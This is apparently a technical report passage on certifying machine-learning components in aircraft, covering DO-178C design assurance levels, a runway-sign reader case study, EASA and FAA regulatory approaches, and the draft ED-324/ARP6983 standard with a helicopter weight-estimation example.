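Dmitriev and colleagues propose a workflow in which system engineers train and freeze the network, then give it to the software team as a finished design to turn into code. This follows model-based development, in which engineers draw a control algorithm as a diagram and derive the code from it. Under DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, such a diagram can serve as the low-level requirements. The written requirements that guided the network's training take the place of the high-level requirements.

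The weights are still unreadable, but they then belong to the low-level requirements, for which DAL D has no objectives, so nobody has to read them. The developer reviews the written requirements and tests the finished program against them, and both steps work for a network. If engineers build the network into a programmable chip instead, DO-254 applies and the problems with tracing and coverage return, but the relevant objectives again do not apply at DAL D.

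Assessors don't examine the low-level design of ordinary DAL D software either, so this is not a loophole for neural networks. A stronger objection is that the committee behind DO-178C chose the short list of DAL D objectives for software that people write. Even a careless programmer who writes a sign detector knows what a sign is, but a network may have learned to detect something that merely appeared near signs in its training images. Tests therefore have to catch more kinds of error in a network, but DO-178C does not require more tests.

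### Are the weights a parameter data item?

Neural network weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of parameter data items. A parameter data item is a set of data, such as a configuration table or a database, that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code. Weights stored in a separate file do this, much as calibration data do in cars.

The developer of such a file must verify "all behavior of the Executable Object Code resulting from the contents". If the file selects one of five display layouts, testers can load each value and look at the result. For a network that examines small colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the calculation is:

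128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 input values

If each value has 256 possible settings, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. Dmitriev and colleagues consider the task impossible for large networks and do not use the category for weights.

Treating the weights as a parameter data item file would also have brought the problem back at DAL D, where the developer must show that any such file is correct and complete. The same weights are therefore subject to a demanding objective if the developer calls them a data file, but to no objective of their own if the developer calls them a low-level design. An assessor could reasonably question the choice to call them a design, especially if the finished program loads them from a file.

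### A runway-sign reader

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the workflow on a hypothetical runway-sign reader. A network finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera as the aircraft taxis. It sorts them into red signs, which give mandatory instructions such as not to enter, and yellow signs, which give information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the lettering. The study focuses on the network and does not assess the text reader, although a misread letter could send a pilot to the wrong taxiway.

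The researchers describe three versions:

| Version | What the aircraft does with the result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads the sign aloud to the pilot | DAL D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot of a dangerous situation and brakes if the pilot does not react | DAL C |
| Autonomy | Uses the signs to taxi without a pilot | DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft |

The same network could serve in all three versions. The team built the DAL D version and required it to find at least 95% of signs, an arbitrary threshold. The team called this measure precision, but most engineers call it recall, because it divides correct detections by the number of real signs and false detections do not lower it.

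The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they generated 500 with the flight simulator FlightGear, using four American airports in different weather and light. They reserved 150 of these for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images.

The real images provide limited evidence. If each of the 50 frames shows one sign, a network that finds 95% of signs on average would find all 50 about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so even a perfect score would not show with 95% confidence that the network meets the requirement. The team also kept retraining until the network passed on the synthetic test images, so those images are a less independent test. The team describes the real-world test as a demonstration of the concept.

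The retraining did help the team find problems in the data. When the team reviewed the missed signs, it most often found too few training images of a particular condition, or inaccurate boxes around the signs in the synthetic images.

The tests for abnormal conditions, which included dim scenes and objects with text that were not signs, were easy to pass. If a sign was hard to see, the network passed by either finding it or reporting nothing, so a network that never reported anything would have passed every test. Missing a sign does little harm when the system only reads signs aloud, because the pilot is still looking out of the window, but it could be the dangerous failure in the version that brakes.

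### The objectives at DAL D

Two of the 13 objectives fell outside the study, the one on parameter data items and one on separating software of different levels. The researchers assessed the other 11:

| Result | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Shown by writing, review or testing | High-level requirements exist; they are accurate and consistent; the program meets them; it copes with abnormal inputs; tests cover every requirement |
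| Met implicitly | High-level requirements comply with system requirements and trace to them |
| Partly covered | Engineers pass any requirements they added during development to the safety assessment |
| Left out | Software architecture; loading the program on the target computer; compatibility with that computer |

Dmitriev and colleagues left out the last group because they saw no need to divide the network into software components, and they saw no difference from ordinary software in the other two objectives. Their reasoning is plausible, but the tests ran on a PC, so the study does not show that the network works on an aircraft computer.

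The two implicit results depend on using one document as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements. This removes a step at which mistakes could enter, but it also removes a second document that might help a reader notice errors in the first.

The team also counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed them against the written ones. The separate written requirements are essential because, if the images were the only specification, reviewers would have no basis for rejecting a bad set of images.

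### Two networks at DAL C

The version that brakes needs DAL C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed addressing these objectives partly through the architecture. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then built such a system, described in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023).

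Two networks process the same image. A conventional program compares their outputs and passes on the first network's output only if the second network detects the same class of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs only DAL D, although the system as a whole is DAL C.

To reduce the risk of shared mistakes, the team used two different network designs, programming languages and developers, and trained the second network on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The system's requirements also call for different hardware and testers.

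The researchers analysed 23 objectives that DAL C adds. They report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the network instead of the finished code, and justifying five through the architecture. Their detailed analysis supports only four of those five: tracing the low-level requirements, identifying additions to them, covering them with tests, and running every statement. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. The researchers write that conventional methods would work for it but that they did not examine the source code.

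The architecture therefore compensates for the link in the chain that the network breaks. It does not make the weights easier to read, and the argument depends on how independent the two networks' errors are. If each network misses 1 sign in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same sign once in 10,000. If a tenth of the first network's misses are also misses for the second, this rises to once in 1,000. The researchers report how closely the two networks' boxes overlap, but not how often both make the same error.

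A shared gap in the requirements could cause such errors. Both sets of images had to meet the same data requirements, which cover signs 10 to 16 metres away. The system requirements, which the team kept from the DAL D version, extend to 75 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres in the half second that the system may take to detect a sign, and needs another 25 metres to stop if it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A system that first recognised the sign at 16 metres would brake too late, whichever network it used.

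The team also built a tool that links each image to the data requirements it fulfils. This restores some of the traceability that the weights lack, and it quickly reveals conditions that few images show. For example, only 48 of the 552 images in one set show snow. But the links can all be correct even when the data requirements omit something, as they do for distance.

The comparison program divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any result of at least 0.32, so two boxes of equal size can be half a sign's width apart and still pass. The team chose this threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, and did not base it on an analysis of how large an error would be dangerous.

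If only one network detects a sign, the program withholds the answer. The aircraft can identify the output as invalid, but nobody receives a warning about the sign. A system that reacted when either network detected a "do not enter" sign would miss fewer signs but brake unnecessarily more often.

### The Statement of Concerns

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering society that writes aviation standards, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019, called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. Its first major document was *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as the Statement of Concerns, which SAE published as AIR6988 and EUROCAE published as ER-022.

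The committee reviewed standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both in aircraft and on the ground. It found them inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, Warwick reported in Aviation Week (*Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*). According to SAE International, the review was meant to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee thus started from the view that existing standards fell short, and set out to describe how before writing a new one, ED-324/ARP6983.

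*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* summarises the committee's reasons. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Three of the reasons also apply to cars: engineers develop the function from data, people cannot read the resulting design, and engineers cannot trace the low-level design to the functions the aircraft needs.

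A design that is hard to understand also affects users. If the sign reader mistakes an advertisement for a sign, the pilot may not know whether to trust its output.

The committee was also concerned that conventional software connected to a network may treat each of the network's answers as certain, although engineers describe its performance with probabilities. The designers of the braking system have to allow for this uncertainty, even if they did not train the network.

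### Do the two findings conflict?

Dmitriev and colleagues agree with most of the committee's analysis, citing the Statement and describing the same problems with tracing and coverage. Dmitriev later co-wrote a paper with other members of the committee, and Schumann presented the sign reader to WG-114 in March 2022.

In his talk *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, Schumann (2022) said that there was no recognised means of compliance for machine learning, "even of low criticality", but that a developer could meet all the objectives at DAL D and C. Both can be true, because a developer may have evidence for every objective while no authority has yet agreed that a trained network can count as low-level requirements.

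The documents also address different questions. The committee asked whether the standards provide enough confidence in machine learning generally and, as Dmitriev and colleagues point out, did not analyse individual objectives in detail. The researchers asked whether a developer could meet the objectives at a given level. At DAL D, a developer may be able to do so even if the committee is right, because the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply at that level.

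Criticality explains less of the difference at DAL C, where the network fails some of the objectives, as expected from the committee's analysis. The researchers use a second network to compensate, so their result supports this two-network architecture more than it supports treating a neural network as ordinary software.

Collins Aerospace has taken a real network through part of the process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

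The FAA approved an issue paper, a document that records how Collins may show compliance. Collins had to describe the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and process, and its test results. The existing framework was therefore usable at DAL D, but Collins and the FAA still had to agree on evidence that DO-178C does not specify. The function is also probably easier to verify than a sign reader, because engineers can use the older algorithm to calculate the expected altitude for a test but have no formula for recognising a sign.

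Such projects had not led to widespread use by late 2024, when *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in entertainment systems. Research continued on the lower criticality levels. For example, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating part of the certification work.

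Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous sign reader, which would be at DAL B or A, for future work. At those levels, a failure could be severe or catastrophic, and the developer would have to meet the strictest forms of the coverage objectives. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores another route for a system at the highest level, called Overarching Properties, in which developers argue that a product has a few general properties instead of working through a long list of objectives.

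## EASA and the FAA: how the aviation regulators treat machine learning

A company that wants to put a trained network into an aircraft needs a regulator's approval. EASA and the FAA both accept that the existing standards leave gaps for machine learning. EASA wrote a general framework and applies it to products as they arrive. The FAA instead began with individual products under its existing rules and expects broader standards to follow, according to the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

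### From a roadmap to draft rules

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020. That year, it also worked with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems, to complete a study of how to assure neural networks, using visual landing guidance as an example. In December 2021, EASA published a concept paper on systems that assist people. A second issue, published in March 2024, extended the paper to systems that share tasks with people.

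The concept papers show companies what EASA is likely to expect, but they are not law. EASA can apply their objectives to a particular product through a special condition, a set of extra requirements for a design feature that the normal rules do not cover. In its second roadmap (May 2023), EASA reported that it was already doing this. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

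EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA (2026), they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which also amended the regulation that governs EASA. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wanted to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

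*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave the consultation period as three months, but the consultation did not close until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not published its responses to the comments in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

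EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). The details below come from the second issue, which is the basis of the rulemaking.

### A second V for learning

EASA's central concept is learning assurance, the planned work used to show with enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, generalise (perform well enough on inputs that were not in its training data) and be robust in adverse conditions.

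For machine learning components, EASA extends the V-model to a W. In the left half, developers prepare data, train a model and test it. In the right half, they turn the model into software or a chip and test it again. The conventional parts of the system still follow the V-model.

The developer starts with requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model and the processing around it. Ordinary projects also start with requirements, but EASA wants the operating conditions described in much more detail. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The developer must trace each condition to a matching operating condition of the whole system, where one exists. In the runway-sign project, this step could have exposed the mismatch between the distances in the system requirements and those in the data requirements. EASA allows a narrower range for the model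 than for the system, but the developer must state it.

The developer also writes requirements for properties of the data, such as its accuracy, its origin and the quality of its labels. If work on the data or the training produces new requirements, the developer passes them back to the engineers who assess the system's safety.

Data management has no real counterpart in the V-model. The developer collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides it into three sets. The training set is for adjusting the weights, the validation set for choosing between versions, and the test set for measuring the result. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data points with the other two. Ideally, EASA wants the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where necessary, such as for conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can do. It makes an exception for networks that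 imitate an existing, accurate model, since that model can supply all the test answers. This exception could perhaps cover Collins's cruise-altitude network, but not a network that reads signs.

To check that the data is complete, the developer can divide the operating conditions into small boxes and count the examples in each. Suppose the sign reader has five conditions with ten steps each:

10⁵ = 100,000 boxes

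The 500 simulated images in the original study could fill at most 0.5% of them. EASA accepts that no single method establishes that a dataset is complete and that most cases need extensive expert judgement. The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as they do in service. These two aims can conflict, because a dataset with enough snow scenes to be complete may show snow far more often than it occurs at the airports.

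Before training, the developer records the type of network, the loss function and the acceptable limits on bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains when a model is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the model changes when the training data changes. The developer must also show that the training is reproducible. Reviewers examine these training choices instead of a readable design.

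The team then tests the trained model against its requirements and on the test set. It checks whether small changes in the training data lead to a very different model, and whether sensor noise changes the answers. It also tests the model on fog and snow, images from outside the operating conditions, and adversarial inputs designed to cause errors. If the model fails and the team retrains it, the test set may no longer be valid, and the team may need a new one. The sign-reader team, which retrained its network until it passed on the simulated test images, would probably have had to collect more test images.

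The second half of the W starts once the developer has frozen the model. Engineers convert it to a format that the aircraft computer can use, perhaps with less precise numbers to save memory, and write the program that runs it. DO-178C applies to that program and DO-254 to custom chips. EASA says graphics processors need new guidance because their parts can interfere with one another in very complex ways.

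The V-model already includes testing the program against its requirements. EASA adds that engineers must run the same test set on the trained model and the implemented version, and explain any difference in the results. They must also assess the effects of any differences between the computers used for training and those used for the final tests. This would address a gap in the sign-reader study, which ran its tests on a PC.

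EASA calls the last addition "verification of verification". The developer checks that the test data covers the full range of operating conditions, that the tests cover every requirement, and that the performance results cover all pairs of conditions, similar to the pair-wise coverage suggested in TR 5469. These checks partly replace structural coverage, which reveals little in a network. Engineers then verify the complete system in the usual way.

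Developers often start from a network that someone else trained. A developer who uses such a network unchanged needs to prepare only test data, and may rely on the supplier's documents for most of the evidence about training. If those documents are inadequate, the developer must meet the training objectives directly, which may be impossible without the original data. If the developer retrains the network for a new task, nearly all the objectives apply again.

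### How far can test results guarantee performance?

One of EASA's objectives is that the developer "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap between the error rate that developers measure and the one they should expect in service. The concept paper draws on the Daedalean study for this subject and gives a bound based on work that the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971:

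gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

Here *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails because the training set happened to be unusual. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples for which the model could reproduce every possible yes-or-no labelling. A simple linear rule that uses nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

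√[(10 × ln 2,000 + ln 20) ÷ 10,000] ≈ 0.089

If the rule is wrong on 1% of its training examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it will be wrong on less than about 10% of inputs in service.

For a neural network, *d* is usually at least comparable to the number of weights. With a VC dimension of 1 million and 10 million training images:

√[(1,000,000 × ln 20 + ln 20) ÷ 10,000,000] ≈ 0.55

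A network with no training errors could then be wrong on up to 55% of inputs. For a yes-or-no question, that guarantee is weaker than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing. Reducing the gap between the error rates in training and on new inputs to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model of that type and every possible kind of data, including data with no pattern. It does not reflect the fact that airport signs look alike or that training tends to find useful patterns. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter bounds in future.

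Meanwhile, a developer can use a bound that depends only on the test set. The simplest version, Hoeffding's inequality, is:

gap < √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2m]

where *m* is the number of test examples. With 150 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is below 10 percentage points, however many weights the network has. With 15,000 images, it is below one point.

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions the network will meet in service. Images from a flight simulator do not meet that assumption, and neither formula accounts for the difference between a simulated airport and a real one. The second formula also fails if the team has retrained the network in response to the test results. A developer can therefore produce a respectable number for EASA fairly easily, but most of the argument still depends on showing where the data came from.

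EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at DAL C or below, because methods for meeting the hardest objectives are immature. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at DAL D.

### Who decides and who acts

EASA also classifies AI into levels by how a system shares authority with people. The right-hand column of the table applies these levels to possible versions of the sign reader.

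| Level | Division of authority | Possible sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supports a person's perception or analysis | Reads a sign aloud |
| 1B | The system also helps the person choose a decision or action | Suggests where to turn |
| 2A | The system carries out tasks that the designers assigned to it, under a person's oversight | Brakes if the pilot does not react |
| 2B | The person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go | Takes over steering when the pilot is busy |
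| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Taxis the aircraft under remote monitoring |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Taxis the aircraft with nobody monitoring it |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for automated analysis that has no direct contact with users and no link to their decisions. At Level 1, the user carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may act, but the user can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA thinks Level 3 may require new accountability arrangements.

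EASA's levels classify how a model is used, since the same weights could appear at any level. Learning assurance applies because developers trained the model, so it belongs to the technology-class approach. EASA treats the criticality of a failure separately from both. A system that only advises a pilot during a landing in fog would be at Level 1, but bad advice could still be disastrous.

Sharing authority brings duties that DO-178C does not cover, including explainability. Engineers and accident investigators need detailed information about how a model reached its output, whereas a pilot needs an explanation brief enough to use in time. For example, a sign reader could show the part of the image it has read and warn the pilot when the view is too poor to read the sign. EASA also wants the system to record data for monitoring its safety in service and investigating accidents.

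The human factors objectives cover how people and the system communicate, correct errors and hand over tasks. They matter most at Level 2B, where the pilot has to know at any moment which tasks the system is doing. If the developer cannot explain the model well enough to meet all the objectives, EASA expects extra measures to reduce the remaining risk.

The ethics-based assessment follows seven themes from an EU expert group, including privacy, fairness and accountability. Some of the duties are close to ordinary safety work. The developer must assess whether users will lose skills and plan training to prevent this, with stricter expectations at Level 2B than at 2A. A pilot who has heard every sign read aloud for years may be slow to notice one when the system fails. Other duties seem to have little to do with a sign reader. According to EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*,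 a Level 2 system must pose no risk of emotional attachment, addiction or manipulation, which makes more sense for a conversational cockpit assistant.

### The FAA starts with systems that have finished learning

The FAA began examining machine learning in about 2021 and held technical meetings with companies over the next two years. It published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap sets out principles for later guidance but does not yet contain detailed certification rules.

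The FAA starts with the existing safety processes and adds new methods only where those are clearly not enough. It wants companies to begin with narrow, less critical functions and to gain experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft and drones. It also plans to rely on standards written by industry committees. It warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

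The FAA separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The sign reader is a learned system, while the network that adjusted the controls of NASA's F-15 in flight was a learning one. The FAA will focus on learned systems first, and EASA's current guidance excludes learning in service. The EU's Machinery Regulation would be easier to apply if it made the same distinction instead of leaving "self-evolving" undefined.

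The FAA uses issue papers to address new kinds of evidence, as it did for Collins's cruise-altitude function. The agreement in that issue paper covers several FAA equipment standards, so it may be useful beyond one installation. Although the neural network was only one part of the software, the FAA did not relax the level of assurance.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model for which companies should set requirements and provide evidence:

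- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data covers all valid inputs

EASA expects evidence on most of these too, but the FAA differs in emphasis. It is wary of relying on a description of the development process and wants measurements of the model that will fly. This is reasonable, since a team can follow every step of EASA's W-shaped process and still produce a poor network. But measurements are only as good as the test data, so the assessor also needs to know how the team chose that data, which is part of the process.

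The FAA's research already extends to DAL A, in its study of a runway alignment system. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways, flight-deck automation and data sharing.

### What each agency would probably ask of the sign reader

For the version that reads signs aloud, the FAA would probably start from DO-178C at DAL D and use an issue paper to specify what extra evidence is needed, as it did with Collins. The company would also need results for the six characteristics. The original study used few real images, so it would provide little information about rare signs or unusual weather.

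EASA would ask for much of the same evidence but would add the W-shaped process, the explanations for pilots and the ethics-based assessment. It can reduce some of this work for less critical systems, but every applicant must carry out the full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics. An FAA applicant has more freedom to propose a short list of evidence but can be less certain that the FAA will accept it.

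The version that brakes would be harder to approve. The researchers argued that two networks that each meet DAL D could together support a DAL C function. EASA does not currently allow developers to lower the assurance level of items within an AI/ML constituent, so each network would probably have to meet DAL C. The second network could still make the aircraft safer, but it would not reduce the work on the first. The FAA might also reject the argument, given its position in the Collins project, though it decides such questions case by case.

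EASA would not initially accept the version that taxis without a pilot, because it is at DAL A or B. It is also a Level 3 system, which EASA covers only in the proposed third issue of the concept paper. The FAA's principles contain no equivalent ban, but a company that proposed such a system first would be ignoring the FAA's advice to start small.

### Objections from pilots and developers

Pilots' groups object to giving AI any authority to act. In a joint position paper reported in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026), the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA insist on human control. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants AI to meet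 the same standards as any other aircraft system.

Taken literally, the objection to giving a network authority to act would rule out most of Level 2, including a system that reads signs and brakes. EASA told Halldale that its framework limits how critical an AI system can be, bars learning in service and requires human oversight. These limits reduce the risk, but the objection remains because a Level 2 system may still act. However, conventional autopilots already act under a pilot's supervision, so authority alone is not a convincing reason to treat a network differently. The objection to opacity is stronger, because engineers can inspect an autopilot's rules.

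The pilots' group also fears that a system may give a made-up answer when it reaches the limits of its intended conditions, without warning the crew. EASA's guidance partly addresses this by requiring developers to monitor those conditions and detect unfamiliar inputs. These measures do not ensure that the crew can react in time, and EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

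Developers complain that EASA tells them what to achieve but not how. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found no official guidance on methods for defining a model's operating conditions. They created a tabular format and tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated data. Their description of the operating conditions was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use but met only some of EASA's objectives.

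EASA has supported a research project, MLEAP, on methods for testing generalisation, data and robustness. It has also said that current technology may not be able to meet some of EASA's objectives. Knowing this helps a company decide whether to start a project, but is less useful to one that has to present its evidence now.

Manufacturers worry most about having to do the approval work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate approvals could make some AI functions too expensive to build. They want EASA and the FAA to accept each other's findings, run joint trial projects and publish more of their requirements for common cases. The agencies have promised to make full use of the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU. Until the agencies agree on a method, the researchers advise companies to design ML components that can meet the stricter agency's requirements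 on each point.

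## ED-324/ARP6983: the machine learning constituent

EUROCAE and SAE International have been jointly writing a standard since 2019 that may give manufacturers the common method they want. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The committee includes people from industry, universities and the aviation authorities. It had not published the standard by early December 2026, so the details below come from Draft 7 and from engineers who have tried to follow the drafts.

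### A new unit between system and software

Engineers divide an aircraft into systems and the systems into items, the separate pieces of software and hardware that DO-178C and DO-254 cover. A trained model doesn't always fit into one item. Part of the model may run on an ordinary processor and part on a programmable chip, and the model also needs code to prepare its input.

The committee therefore placed a new unit, the machine learning constituent, between the system and the items. Its members presented Draft 7 at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), define the constituent as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The developer has to set the boundary. In the runway-sign reader, the constituent would include the code that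 resizes the camera image for the network but not the loudspeaker that announces the sign to the pilot.

A machine learning constituent either contains several items or is part of a single item. The first kind might consist of a chip that runs the network and a separate program that prepares the images. The second might be a network inside a tablet application that also contains a lot of ordinary code.

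Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that assuring each item separately is not enough, because engineers have to check that the whole installed model still behaves like the trained one. If half of a network runs on a chip and half in software, each half may pass its own tests while small rounding differences add up across the two. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new layer to DO-297, which covers aircraft computers that several functions share.

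The existing standards stay in force around the constituent:

| Place | In aircraft | In air traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| Above: the whole system | ARP4754/ED-79, with ARP4761/ED-135 for safety assessment | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 |
| The constituent | ARP6983/ED-324 | ARP6983/ED-324 |
| Below and beside: software | DO-178C/ED-12C | DO-278A/ED-109A or ED-153 |
| Below and beside: electronic hardware | DO-254/ED-80 | DO-254/ED-80 |

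Committee members had looked for existing guidance they could reuse. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) compared other standards and guidelines with the committee's draft objectives for learning assurance. Only three of these documents covered more than half of the objectives. This suggests that adopting one of them would have left large gaps, though it doesn't show that the documents are poor, since the committee wrote the objectives itself.

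### From requirements to a trained model

The process follows the W shape that EASA also uses. Engineers write requirements for the constituent and design its architecture before they work on data and training. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which follows an interim draft of the standard, engineers derive the constituent's operating conditions from the system's, then derive the dataset from the constituent's conditions. The team must also check that the requirements are complete and suit the purpose (validation), and that the data and the trained model meet them (verification).

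Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA applied these steps to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. The model uses 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, taken 25 times at half-second intervals. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) assume the model needs DAL C.

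No formula links the measurements to the weight, so the team couldn't state the correct output for a given input and wrote statistical requirements instead. The average error had to be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and the model had to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight. On separate test data, the results were 1.9% and 84.9%. The team also required 99% confidence that the true values lay within 5% of the measured ones. It calculated that this required at least 1,811 test samples, and it had 2,110.

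An average can hide rare, large errors. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 1% of the maximum weight on 99 take-offs out of 100, and by 20% on the other one:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

The model would easily meet the limit on average error. But one intended use is a system that warns pilots about terrain, and an estimate 20% too low could make the helicopter seem able to climb faster than it can. The team would need a further requirement on the largest errors to rule this out.

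### From the trained model to the flight computer

The second half of the process starts from a model description, which records the network's operations, their order and the weights. The description leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. Engineers turn it into software under DO-178C or hardware under DO-254.

The installed model has to keep the properties that the team verified in the trained one. According to Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, the draft objectives don't prescribe how to achieve this and are open to interpretation. They propose an error budget. For an average error, measured on the same test data, it works like this:

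average error of the installed model ≤ average error of the trained model + largest change in any answer

The weight estimator had an average error of 1.9%, against a limit of 3%. The installation could therefore change any estimate by up to 1.1% of the maximum weight without causing the model to fail its requirement.

The helicopter project team set a stricter rule, requiring the installed model's outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit. The team tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight passed. In the ninth, the processor combined a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changed the rounding. A stricter compiler setting fixed the problem.

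The handover to DO-178C was harder. Valot and colleagues call it "a tricky question" because it is unclear how the constituent's requirements relate to the high-level requirements that DO-178C starts from. They treat the two as identical. This is simple, but DO-178C testers then receive statistical requirements, which the standard was hardly written to handle.

The team also stored the weights as a parameter data item, so that it could retrain the model without changing the code or its documents. The sign-reader researchers had avoided that category because the developer must verify all the behaviour that such a file produces. The helicopter team limited how large the weights could be and checked mathematically that no calculation inside the network could exceed its permitted range. This check shows that the program can handle the weights safely, but the team still relies on the test data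 to show that the weights give good estimates, so a strict assessor might not accept the file as fully verified.

### How the level changes the work

The committee calls ED-324's objectives "modulated", meaning that the effect of a failure on the system determines which objectives the developer must meet and what evidence it must produce. DO-178C works the same way, but its short list of objectives for DAL D doesn't cover how a network was trained. ED-324 has objectives for the data and the training, so a company with a DAL D network would probably have more to do than the sign-reader team did. The committee warned in August 2025 that the number of objectives could still change.

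### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service. The limit for aircraft is DAL C. The matching limits for air traffic systems are AL 3 and SWAL 2, on the two scales for ground software. The committee plans to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

In December 2024, the committee published SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 25-page taxonomy to help companies tell the techniques apart. It classifies AI techniques for aircraft and air traffic management, with most attention to supervised learning. It deliberately contains no guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so a company can use it only to identify what kind of technique it has.

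The weight estimation system includes a second model that recognises unfamiliar inputs. This model is meant to make the system safer, but it falls outside the standard because it learned without labels and the standard covers only supervised learning. The team left it out of the constituent for now but would like to include it later because both models use the same prepared data.

The first issue also omits information security and human factors. The committee has set up a subgroup for each and plans separate reports. Until those reports are published, a company whose pilots must decide when to trust a network needs other guidance, such as EASA's concept paper.

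The committee chose the cap at DAL C because it "guards against novelty uncertainties". Nobody has much experience of trained models in airliners, so any weakness that the process misses should appear first where it can do limited harm. That is sensible, although the cap doesn't make such a weakness less likely. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the more practical reason that committee members haven't agreed on guidance for DAL A and B.

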